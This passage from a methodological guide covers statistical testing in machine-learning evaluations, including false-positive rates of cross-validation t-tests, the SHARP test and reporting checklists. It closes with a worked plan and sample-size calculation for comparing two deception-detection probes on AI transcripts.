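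The share of invalid tests showed no detectable change over the five years and no detectable link with a journal's impact factor, a 14-point score for the rigour of its policies, or whether a paper's data and code were available. But six valid tests are too few to show much. All 16 papers that shared neither data nor code used invalid tests, which would happen about 62% of the time even if sharing made no difference. This was already the result most favourable to sharing, so the comparison could not have shown a benefit. The raw count is better evidence, since 188 of the 194 papers that shared data or code also used invalid tests. Published code lets a reviewer see which test a team ran, but the reviewer still has to know that the test is invalid.

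The audit covers only biomedical research, and no comparable count of statistical tests appears to exist for AI safety or interpretability. The closest is *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), which examined the assumptions behind causal claims in ten papers on circuits, SAEs, probes and related methods, but not the papers' significance tests.

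The 97% figure may not carry over to safety research, where many comparisons use one fixed test set instead of cross-validation. Zeng and colleagues also say that people who develop machine learning algorithms mostly report scores without any statistical test, and the survey of benchmark papers that Arawjo cites is consistent with this. Safety researchers therefore probably omit tests more often than they use invalid ones.

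Some interpretability researchers do address the problem. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) warns that its test treats examples as independent, which may overstate the evidence when the examples share topics, templates or sources. As a check, the paper calculates each effect separately on the even-numbered and odd-numbered examples and looks for effects with the same sign in both. This removes only some false effects, because two independent halves will agree in sign half the time even when the true effect is zero, and examples from one template can end up in both halves.

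### Simulations with equally good models

To measure false positive rates, Zeng and colleagues needed pairs of models that were equally good by construction. They drew a random sample from a large data set and made two copies of the sample. They independently shuffled the labels of the same share of examples in each copy. They trained the same algorithm on both copies, using the same folds, and tested both models against the original labels. The two models made different mistakes, but neither had an advantage on average, so any significant difference was a false positive.

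Zeng and colleagues used 14 combinations of data set and sample size, with samples of 100 to 2,000 examples. The data sets covered handwritten digits, brain scans, forest types and metabolic networks. Testing the 14 combinations with ten levels of label noise and three ways of choosing hyperparameters gave 420 scenarios. For each scenario, they repeated the comparison on up to 100 non-overlapping samples.

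| Test and data | False positives, one round of ten folds | False positives, 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| t-test on fold averages, all scenarios | 19% | 77% |
| t-test on fold averages, metabolic networks | 24% | 81% |
| t-test on single items, metabolic networks | 38% | 84% |
| t-test on fold averages, forest types | 13% | 72% |
| DeLong's test on single items, forest types | 21% | 77% |

With one round of ten-fold cross-validation, the overall false positive rate was 19%, and the rate was significantly above 5% in about 64% of the scenarios. With 30 rounds, the overall rate was 77%, and the rate was significantly above 5% in every scenario. With more rounds, the rate approached 100%. The formula for correlated differences gives almost exactly these two overall rates if the correlation between folds is about 0.13.

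Some of the audited papers entered every test item into the test separately instead of averaging within folds. DeLong's test, which compares two AUCs, works this way. Entering items separately makes the problem worse because all the items in a fold share the same trained models, so a lucky training set raises many scores at once. A team would risk the same error if it cross-validated two probes on 200 transcripts and then applied McNemar's test to all 200 pairs of verdicts. McNemar's test ignores how the results would change with other training data, so it can miss much of the variance. In a simulated example in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026), a formula that treats the trained models as fixed misses 45% of the main part of the variance.

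### Why the corrected test failed in one simulation and held in another

The corrected resampled t-test did much better than the ordinary one, but its false positive rate was still significantly above 5% in 44% of the scenarios with ten folds and 19% of those with five.

The 44% exaggerates the problem. With 100 samples per scenario, ten false positives are enough for a rate significantly above 5%. A test with a true rate of 9% in every scenario would reach ten in about 40% of them. The formula predicts a rate of about 9% for 30 rounds of ten folds if the correlation is 0.13 instead of the 0.1 that the corrected test assumes. Zeng and colleagues describe the excess as mild.

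The excess probably comes from how the pairs of models were built. The correction does not account for correlation due to the choice of training data, which is the main kind in these simulations. Both models in a pair use the same algorithm, so no test item favours either model on average, and one can do better only through luck in which training labels were shuffled. Any two training sets share most of those labels, so this luck carries over from fold to fold.

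O'Connell and Speiser derive the condition under which the correction is right for random splits. Let p be the share of the data used for training and q the share used for testing. Let V be the variance, across examples, of the effect that training on an example has on the model's average loss. Let C be the covariance between that effect and the loss on the same example when it is in the test set. To a first approximation, the correction is right only if

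2pC = (q − p)V

When nine tenths of the data is used for training, C has to be −0.44V for the correction to be the right size. In the simulations of Zeng and colleagues, C should be zero because no item favours either copy, but V is positive, so the correction is too small. With other methods, it can be too large.

When a team trains a method to minimise the same loss that it reports, C and V both shrink towards zero and the condition holds. Researchers usually train probes by logistic regression but report accuracy or AUC, so the correction may not be exact for probe comparisons.

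When Zeng and colleagues repeated their study under a second simulation scheme, the corrected test kept its false positive rate at or below 5%, as expected if its accuracy depends on how the two methods differ. Training the same probe on labels from two different LLM judges closely resembles the first scheme, so a team making that comparison should be suspicious of a corrected p-value just below 0.05.

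The corrected test also fails when researchers average the differences from the ten folds within each round, as some do, and enter the 30 averages instead of the 300 differences. Averages from different rounds are much more strongly correlated than differences from single folds, so the correction is far too small and the false positive rate is high.

### How the SHARP test works

An ordinary run of cross-validation does not reveal the correlation between folds. The Split-Half Repeated (SHARP) test of Zeng and colleagues gets the missing information by dividing the data differently. For 200 transcripts and five folds, it works as follows:

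1. Divide the transcripts at random into two halves of 100.
2. Run five-fold cross-validation of both recipes within the first half and average the five differences. Do the same within the second half.
3. Repeat both steps with new random halves, for example 60 times, to get 60 pairs of averages.
4. Estimate the variance and the correlation from these pairs, and divide the overall average by its standard error.

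The two averages in a pair have no transcripts in common, so they are independent. As in Nadeau and Bengio's conservative Z, half of their squared difference is therefore equal, on average, to σ², the full variance of one such average. Averages from different rounds do have transcripts in common and therefore have some correlation ρ. Half of their squared difference comes to only σ²(1 − ρ) on average. Comparing the two figures reveals ρ. Ordinary cross-validation provides only differences of the second kind, which is why it cannot separate σ² from ρ. With J rounds, the standard error of the overall average is

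σ √(1/(2J) + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Suppose recipe A leads by 6 points over 60 rounds. Half the squared difference between two averages has a mean of 36 within pairs and 21.6 between rounds. Then σ is 6 points, ρ is 1 − 21.6/36 = 0.4, and the standard error is 3.8 points. The lead is 1.58 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.11. An ordinary t-test on the same 120 averages would give a t-statistic of about 14.

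Zeng and colleagues use a more refined calculation, which finds the most likely values of σ² and ρ assuming the true lead is zero. They chose it from several versions because it controlled false positives best on separate simulated data.

Bengio and Grandvalet proved that, for a single run of cross-validation on the whole data set, no estimate of the variance is unbiased for every kind of data. SHARP is consistent with this proof because it estimates the variance of a different score, one based on halves of the data. The conservative Z, SHARP's closest relative, uses halves only to estimate the variance and calculates the lead from the full data set. Zeng and colleagues did not include it among the 12 older tests they used for comparison.

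### Power and intervals

To measure power, Zeng and colleagues shuffled labels in only one of the two copies, so the model trained on the clean copy was better. The table compares SHARP with the two best-known alternatives. The second column shows how many of 200 transcripts each test would use to train a probe.

| Test | Training transcripts | False positives | Power compared with SHARP | Coverage of 95% intervals |
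|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP, five folds | 80 | Controlled | – | 96% |
| Corrected t-test, five folds | 160 | Slightly high in one scheme, controlled in the other | Slightly lower in one scheme, similar in the other | 95% on average, but uneven in one scheme |
| 5×2 test | 100 | Controlled | 27.8 percentage points lower | Near 100% |

SHARP's large advantage over the 5×2 test is expected, since that test estimates the lead from a single difference. The 5×2 test's intervals are also much wider than necessary, so they almost always contain the true difference. The advantage over the corrected t-test is small and depends on the simulation. SHARP's main benefit is that its false positive rate stayed close to 5% in both schemes without requiring a guess about the correlation.

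The 420 scenarios come from only four data sets, with one algorithm for each, and none involved the activations of a language model. SHARP's designers ran all the comparisons, and no independent test of SHARP appears to have been published.

### The cost of training on half the data

With 200 transcripts, SHARP trains each probe on 80 (with five folds) or 90 (with ten), while ordinary ten-fold cross-validation trains on 180. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller training set can change which method wins. The interval has the same limitation, because they took the true difference to be the average of the cross-validated differences over all their samples, which for SHARP would mean models trained on half the data. The 96% coverage therefore does not show how well the interval describes the recipes when they are trained on the full dataset.

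Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) give an example of such a reversal in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*. They trained image networks to recognise cancer in tissue samples and scored them on about 245,000 other images. DenseNet121 scored 2.6 points higher than MobileNetV2 with 24 training images but 0.9 points lower with 240, and the order changed somewhere between 80 and 240. A team with 300 images would train on 240 of them in ordinary five-fold cross-validation but on only 120 with SHARP, so the two procedures could favour different networks. SHARP is likely to underrate probes with many parameters, because they tend to need more data.

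Halving the data also causes problems when one class is rare. Zeng and colleagues left out the smallest samples of handwritten digits because they could not guarantee that every test fold would contain every digit. If only 20 of 200 transcripts are deceptive, each half contains about ten, and splitting a half into ten folds leaves about one deceptive transcript per fold. The team also has to keep all transcripts from the same scenario in one half, or the halves will not be independent.

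Sixty rounds of five folds in two halves take 600 training runs per recipe, without tuning. This is a modest amount of computation for linear probes, but it is infeasible for methods that retrain a language model.

Zeng and colleagues recommend SHARP as the default but consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative, especially for small samples. Many safety studies have small samples, including the one with 200 transcripts. A team that has the resources to run both tests could use SHARP to check the correlation that the corrected t-test assumes. If the two tests give different results, comparing the recipes at several training sizes would show whether the smaller training sets are the reason.

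The corrected test has low power in small samples. Eve and colleagues applied it to 14 comparisons between image networks that they had already shown to differ. With 20 random splits, it missed the difference in all 50 runs for nine of the 14 comparisons. It did best in two comparisons with 800 images and leads of about 4 points, where it detected the difference in 26% and 32% of runs. In those two comparisons, the average score over 20 splits ranked the networks correctly every time, so average scores can identify the better method even when the test usually fails to detect a difference.

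Eve and colleagues also compared each network with itself on different splits of the same images, and the corrected test gave a false positive in at most 8% of runs. This is weak evidence that the test is well calibrated. The correction is meant to prevent errors that arise when an unrepresentative sample favours one side, which could not happen here because both sides used the same network and images.

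## 2024 to 2026: reporting rules and a worked procedure

Conferences and standards bodies have written rules for reporting machine learning experiments and evaluations. Most of these rules concern disclosure, so researchers have to describe their error bars and settings but still decide how many items to test, which statistical test to use and how to correct for multiple comparisons.

### What the rules ask for

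NeurIPS (2026) rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist, which authors fill in with yes, no or not applicable. NeurIPS asks for error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests for the experiments behind the main claims. Authors should state what the error bars capture, such as variation between seeds or data splits, and how they calculated them. They should also explain how they chose hyperparameters, and disclose whether the project took more computation than the published experiments, for instance because some runs failed. The checklist sets no minimum sample size and does not mention multiple comparisons.

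Answering "no" with a proper justification is usually not a reason for rejection, and one of the conference's examples of a justification is that error bars would have taken too much computation. The 2026 template is stricter about whether the claims match the results and whether others can reproduce the results. It states that reviewers will view a "no" to either question unfavorably.

Two older checklists, the *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* (2020) and the ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) for a language-processing conference, cover tuning in more detail. Both include items for the range of each hyperparameter, the method of choosing among settings, and the exact number of training and evaluation runs. Readers need this information to judge whether two methods had the same tuning budget.

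REFORMS (2024) is a checklist by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues for scientists who use machine learning. It covers sample size, hyperparameter choice, uncertainty estimates, the justification of any statistical tests, and how researchers kept training and test data separate. Many of the data leaks in the group's earlier survey came from failures to separate the two.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued two documents on language model evaluation in early 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) presents the first, a draft of voluntary practices. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026), the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors for scores and limiting claims to what the benchmark supports.

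The second document, which NIST summarises in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two language models can differ significantly in the first but not the second, because only estimates of the second include uncertainty from the choice of questions. NIST also recommends considering a regression model that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. In tests on 22 language models, this method gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. Arawjo notes that such regression models are hard to fit to small samples, so they are of limited use to a team with 60 transcripts.

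The most specific advice is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network tells evaluators to choose the number of items with a power calculation where possible, to tune on separate data from what they use for reported results, and to record every setting they tried and discarded. It calls tuning on the reported data one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The document covers tests of what models can do, but not red-teaming or tests of how models tend to behave, and it has no rule for multiple comparisons.

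For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers, extracted 730 recommendations, and grouped them into a framework that includes preregistration, data splits and baselines. Their software uses existing sources to fill in a standard record, or card, for each published score. The cards show which information is missing, but evaluators may leave any field blank. The cards omit decisions made before a test, such as a commitment to one metric, and rely on separate preregistration systems for those.

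### Whether checklists change practice

There is little evidence that checklists make conclusions more reliable. Recht (2025), in *Standard Error of What Now*, points out that NeurIPS introduced its checklist as an experiment in 2021 but had no control group. The checklist has since doubled to 3,800 words. A single question about error bars has grown into a paragraph on normal distributions and asymmetric intervals, and Recht objects that nobody has shown this improves the papers.

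The indirect evidence is not encouraging. Zeng and colleagues detected no benefit from stricter journal policies in their biomedical audit, though they could easily have missed one. Navaie found that nine of ten alignment papers discussed their limitations properly, but only one met the standard for complete reporting. Getting researchers to add a paragraph on limitations seems easier than getting them to change how they run and report an experiment.

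Voluntary documentation has a poor record too. Reuel and colleagues applied their cards to about 102,000 published results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time. These figures describe public reporting in general and do not measure whether any checklist works.

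A checklist also comes too late to prevent most of the problems, because authors fill it in after they have chosen the sample size, tuned the methods and looked at the test data.

### A plan for probe A and probe B

In the earlier example, a team's probe A classified 78% of 200 transcripts correctly and its probe B classified 72%. Suppose the team's company uses B now and will switch if A is better. The first result is a good reason to run a larger comparison. The team is following up A because A did well on those 200 transcripts, so it should not count them towards the new result.

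Before collecting test data, the team preregisters its decisions by writing them down and depositing a dated copy that it cannot alter. The International Network recommends that colleagues also review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before anyone gets access to the model. The draft has blanks for the numbers, so a later change to the main metric is hard to miss.

| Decision | What the team writes down |
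|---|---|
| Claim | Finished probe A classifies more new transcripts correctly than finished probe B |
| Population | Office-work conversations with one named model, in scenarios that neither probe has seen |
| Primary metric | Accuracy, with each probe's threshold fixed on development data |
| Smallest lead that matters | 5 percentage points |
| Main comparison | A against B, two-sided, at the 5% level |
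| Other comparisons | A against an LLM judge and against a published probe |
| Exclusions | Transcripts that two experts label differently, with the number reported |
| Test set | 756 transcripts from 252 scenarios, used once |

The team will make the other two comparisons only if the main one is significant, and will then apply Holm's method to those two. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. If A and B are equally accurate, the main comparison will be significant at most 5% of the time, and if they differ, Holm's method limits the risk in the other two. The main comparison needs no correction, but only because the team chose it as the main one before seeing any results.

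After preregistering, the team can still run other analyses. If it finds that A does badly on long transcripts, it can report that as something to test next. A registered plan also doesn't have to be carried out in full. Navaie registered a study of at least 30 papers with two people coding each one, then published a pilot of ten papers with one coder. Because the plan is public, readers can see how far the pilot falls short of it.

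### How many transcripts

For a paired comparison, the number of items depends on the lead the team wants to detect, Δ, and on the share of items on which only one probe is right, d. For 80% power at the 5% level,

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d/Δ² = 7.85 d/Δ²

With d = 0.20 and Δ = 0.05, this gives 628, or about 630 transcripts. Halving the lead quadruples the number.

| Items on which only one probe is right | 10-point lead | 5-point lead | 3-point lead |
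|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 110 | 440 | 1,220 |
| 20% | 160 | 630 | 1,740 |
| 30% | 240 | 940 | 2,620 |

In the first study the probes disagreed on 28 of 200 transcripts, or 14%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 20%. The team plans for 20% because labelling some extra transcripts wastes less effort than running an inconclusive study. For Δ it uses the smallest lead that would justify the switch rather than the 6 points it observed. A lead that prompted a second study is probably an overestimate, and planning around it would make the second study too small.

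The formula assumes independent transcripts. If the team generates three transcripts from each scenario, and the differences between the probes have a correlation of 0.1 within a scenario, it needs 1.2 times as many transcripts, or 756 from 252 scenarios. With ten transcripts per scenario, it would need about 1,200 transcripts but only 120 scenarios. Which option takes less time depends on how long it takes to write a scenario compared with labelling a transcript.

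In question-answering tests, the team also has to choose between asking more questions and collecting more answers to each. NIST gives an example of two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others, so a more precise score requires more questions. On a task about logical fallacies, they answered the same question less consistently, so repeated answers would help more.

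### Tuning, splitting and testing

Suppose the team collects 1,200 new transcripts from 400 scenarios. It first removes near-duplicates, then draws 252 scenarios at random for the test set, keeping all transcripts from a scenario together. Scenarios that come from the same template also stay together. The transcripts from the other 148 scenarios join the original 200 transcripts as development data.

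This split is unusual. The International Network suggests 20 to 30% of the items as a starting point for the final test set, which here would be 240 to 360 transcripts, less than half of what the power calculation requires. The Network adds that a set's absolute size matters more than its percentage. A team without enough transcripts to fill both sets should use cross-validation instead of accepting a tiny test set.

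The team tries 40 settings for each recipe, drawn at random from ranges of equal width, and selects the best by cross-validation on the development data, keeping each scenario in a single fold. Each recipe gets its own search because an equal budget does not require identical settings. For language models, the Network similarly says evaluators should always score answers the same way, but that a prompt that suits one model may lead them to underestimate another.

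Informal tuning counts towards the tuning budget. If someone spent a month adjusting method A by hand before the study, the team should spend comparable effort on method B or state the imbalance next to the result. Recording every setting, seed and score with a script is more reliable than reconstructing the search afterwards.

After tuning, the team stores both probes and their thresholds and runs them once on the test set. Suppose both probes are right on 500 transcripts, only A on 98, only B on 54, and neither on 104. A's accuracy is 79.1% and B's is 73.3%, so A leads by 5.8 percentage points.

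To account for transcripts that share a scenario, the team averages the difference between the probes over the three transcripts in each scenario, then runs a paired t-test on the 252 averages. If these averages have a standard deviation of 28 points, the standard error is 28/√252 = 1.8 points. The 95% interval for the lead is 2.3 to 9.3 points, and the p-value is about 0.001. McNemar's test on the individual transcripts would have given a p-value of about 0.0004, which slightly overstates the evidence.

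The main result is significant, so the team tests the other two comparisons. A leads the LLM judge by 3.9 points (p = 0.03) and the published probe by 2.2 points (p = 0.21). Holm's limit for the smaller p-value is 0.025, so neither lead is significant, although 0.03 would have passed the usual 0.05 threshold if it were the only comparison. The team reports both leads with their intervals and does not claim that A is the best of the four.

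The paper could state its main result as: "On 756 held-out transcripts from 252 scenarios, probe A was 5.8 points more accurate than probe B (95% interval 2.3 to 9.3)." The surrounding text should give the registered test and p-value, the number of settings tried for each recipe (40), the number of excluded transcripts, and any departure from the plan. An appendix should list the score of every setting and every extra analysis, including those that favoured B.

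The interval supports switching to A if any improvement is worth having. It does not show that A's lead is at least the 5 points the team cared about, because the true lead could be as small as 2.3 points. If switching is expensive, the company may want more data before deciding.

To support a claim that recipe A is better than recipe B, the team still needs to compare several training runs of each. It can train each recipe with ten seeds and test all 20 probes on the same transcripts. Suppose the average lead is 5.1 points and the lead varies between pairs of seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. The seeds then contribute a standard error of 2/√10 = 0.6 points. Combining this in quadrature with the 1.8 points from the test set gives an interval of 1.4 to 8.8 points. The interval doesn't account for variation in the training data, for which the team has to collect new transcripts or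 use cross-validation.

### Matching the analysis to the design

The table lists a default for each common design. The sections on cross-validation and on small evaluations give the reasons for each default and the settings in which it fails.

| Design | Analysis | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| One test set, pass-or-fail scores | Mid-p McNemar test and Bonett-Price interval, or a paired t-test on source averages if items share many sources | Two finished probes on new items of the same kind |
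| Cross-validation on one dataset | Corrected resampled t-test, or SHARP if half the data is enough for training | Two recipes on training sets of roughly that size |
| Several datasets | Wilcoxon signed-rank test on one difference per independent source, with at least six sources | Two recipes on a new dataset of the same kind |
| Several seeds, one test set | Average each item's scores over seeds, compare the methods item by item, and resample seeds and items together for the interval | Two recipes with this training data |

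If the team makes more than one comparison, it can add Holm's method to any of these tests, or the Benjamini-Hochberg method if it is only screening.

The right test is often no harder to run than the wrong one. The documentation for the Python library scikit-learn includes a worked example of the corrected t-test, *Statistical comparison of models using grid search*. It compares four versions of a classifier on 100 artificial examples, using ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation. The best version has an average AUC of 0.94 and the second best 0.93. For the difference between these two, an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of 0.005, and the corrected test gives 0.227.

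The example code ranks the versions by score before it calculates one-sided p-values, so the direction of each test depends on the data. Anyone copying the code should use two-sided p-values instead. These would be twice as large, at 0.01 and 0.45 for the top two versions. The example's conclusions would not change, but a borderline result could.

### What to do with 60 items

Many teams cannot collect 756 labelled transcripts. Suppose this team has 60, each from a separate scenario, and the probes disagree on 20% of them. The study has 80% power only if the true lead is about 16 points or more. If A's true lead is 5 points, a mid-p McNemar test will detect it about 12% of the time. Any significant result would also exaggerate the lead, because the observed gap must be at least 8 points to be significant at this sample size.

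If A alone is right on eight transcripts and B alone on four, the Bonett-Price interval for A's lead runs from −5 to 18 points. This rules out a very large advantage for B but leaves most other possibilities open. The team can still publish the interval, call the comparison exploratory, and release the item-by-item results so others can pool them with their own. "We found no significant difference" would be a poor summary, because many readers would take it to mean the probes are equally good.

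Collecting more data is better if the team can do it, but it has to decide how to do so before testing. If it tests the first 60 transcripts at the 5% level, adds another 60 when the result is not significant, and tests all 120 at the same level, its false positive rate rises to about 8%. It can avoid this by treating the first 60 as a pilot and testing only new transcripts, or by using a confidence sequence, which it can check after every transcript.

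A third option is to narrow the claim. Sixty transcripts may be enough to show that a probe does better than guessing, or that it catches a kind of deception that every earlier probe missed. If the team mainly wants to know why the probes fail, it will learn more from reading the 12 transcripts on which they disagree than from a p-value.

### Objections to formal testing

A test adds little when the gap between two methods is far beyond sampling error, and some researchers argue that a large effect needs no test. If A alone is right on 20 of 60 transcripts and B alone on two, the exact p-value is about 0.0001, but it's clear without calculating it that A did better. An interval for the difference in accuracy is still useful because it runs from 15 to 43 percentage points, and a company might act differently at the two ends.

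The rest of the procedure matters more when the effect is large. When a new method wins by a wide margin, as the attack with 392 attempts did against a method with one, the team should first check for unequal budgets, leaked labels and a badly tuned baseline.

Recht goes further and doubts that error bars help at all on small tests. With only 15 questions, he writes, "Just look at the answers!" He adds that a machine that solves even one very hard problem is interesting. He is right when the claim is that a model can do something, since one checked example can establish that. Reading the answers also exposes faulty questions and judging errors that no formula would find. But if one model solves nine of 15 problems and another solves seven, reading the answers won't show which would do better on the next 15.

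He also observes that the big advances in machine learning, such as attention mechanisms, came from intuition and not from significance tests. That is fair as an account of where ideas come from, but thousands of other people also tried those ideas on their own problems and kept the ones that worked. Most safety methods don't get this check. When only one team has tested a deception probe, on one model, we depend more on its first evaluation to judge whether it works.

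A second objection is that data are easy to collect, so a team should gather more instead of arguing over tests. This is good advice for behaviours that a program can score, such as whether a model refuses a request or gets a sum right. With 10,000 independent items, the choice between reasonable tests seldom matters.

If an expert needs 15 minutes to label a transcript for deception, labeling 756 transcripts takes 189 hours, not counting the time to check the labels. Generating transcripts takes less work, but 10,000 of them from only 20 scenarios provide only about as much information as 99 independent ones if the differences between the probes have a correlation of 0.2 within scenarios. More test data also won't correct a biased judge or an unfair tuning budget.

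The strongest objection to rules like these is that they slow down exploratory work. A researcher who tries several ideas a day cannot register each one and collect 756 transcripts for it, and should not try to. The 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines make some allowance for early work, with one category for highly novel ideas that go beyond what a single paper can validate and another for negative results.

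Testing every exploratory idea for significance is a poor way to filter them. Suppose a team tries 50 changes to its probe on 60 transcripts each. Five of them improve accuracy by 5 points and the other 45 have no effect. With 12% power, the team can expect 0.6 significant improvements among the five and about 1.1 among the 45, so nearly two thirds of its significant improvements would be false. It would do better to rank the changes by their scores on development data, take the best few forward, and spend its labelling budget on one proper comparison.

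The team therefore needs the full procedure only for the claim that goes into the abstract or decides which probe the company uses. During exploration, it needs only to keep an automatic log of what it tried and leave the test set alone, because it cannot do either later. Calculating intervals also takes almost no effort, since Arawjo's package does it from a spreadsheet in four lines of code.
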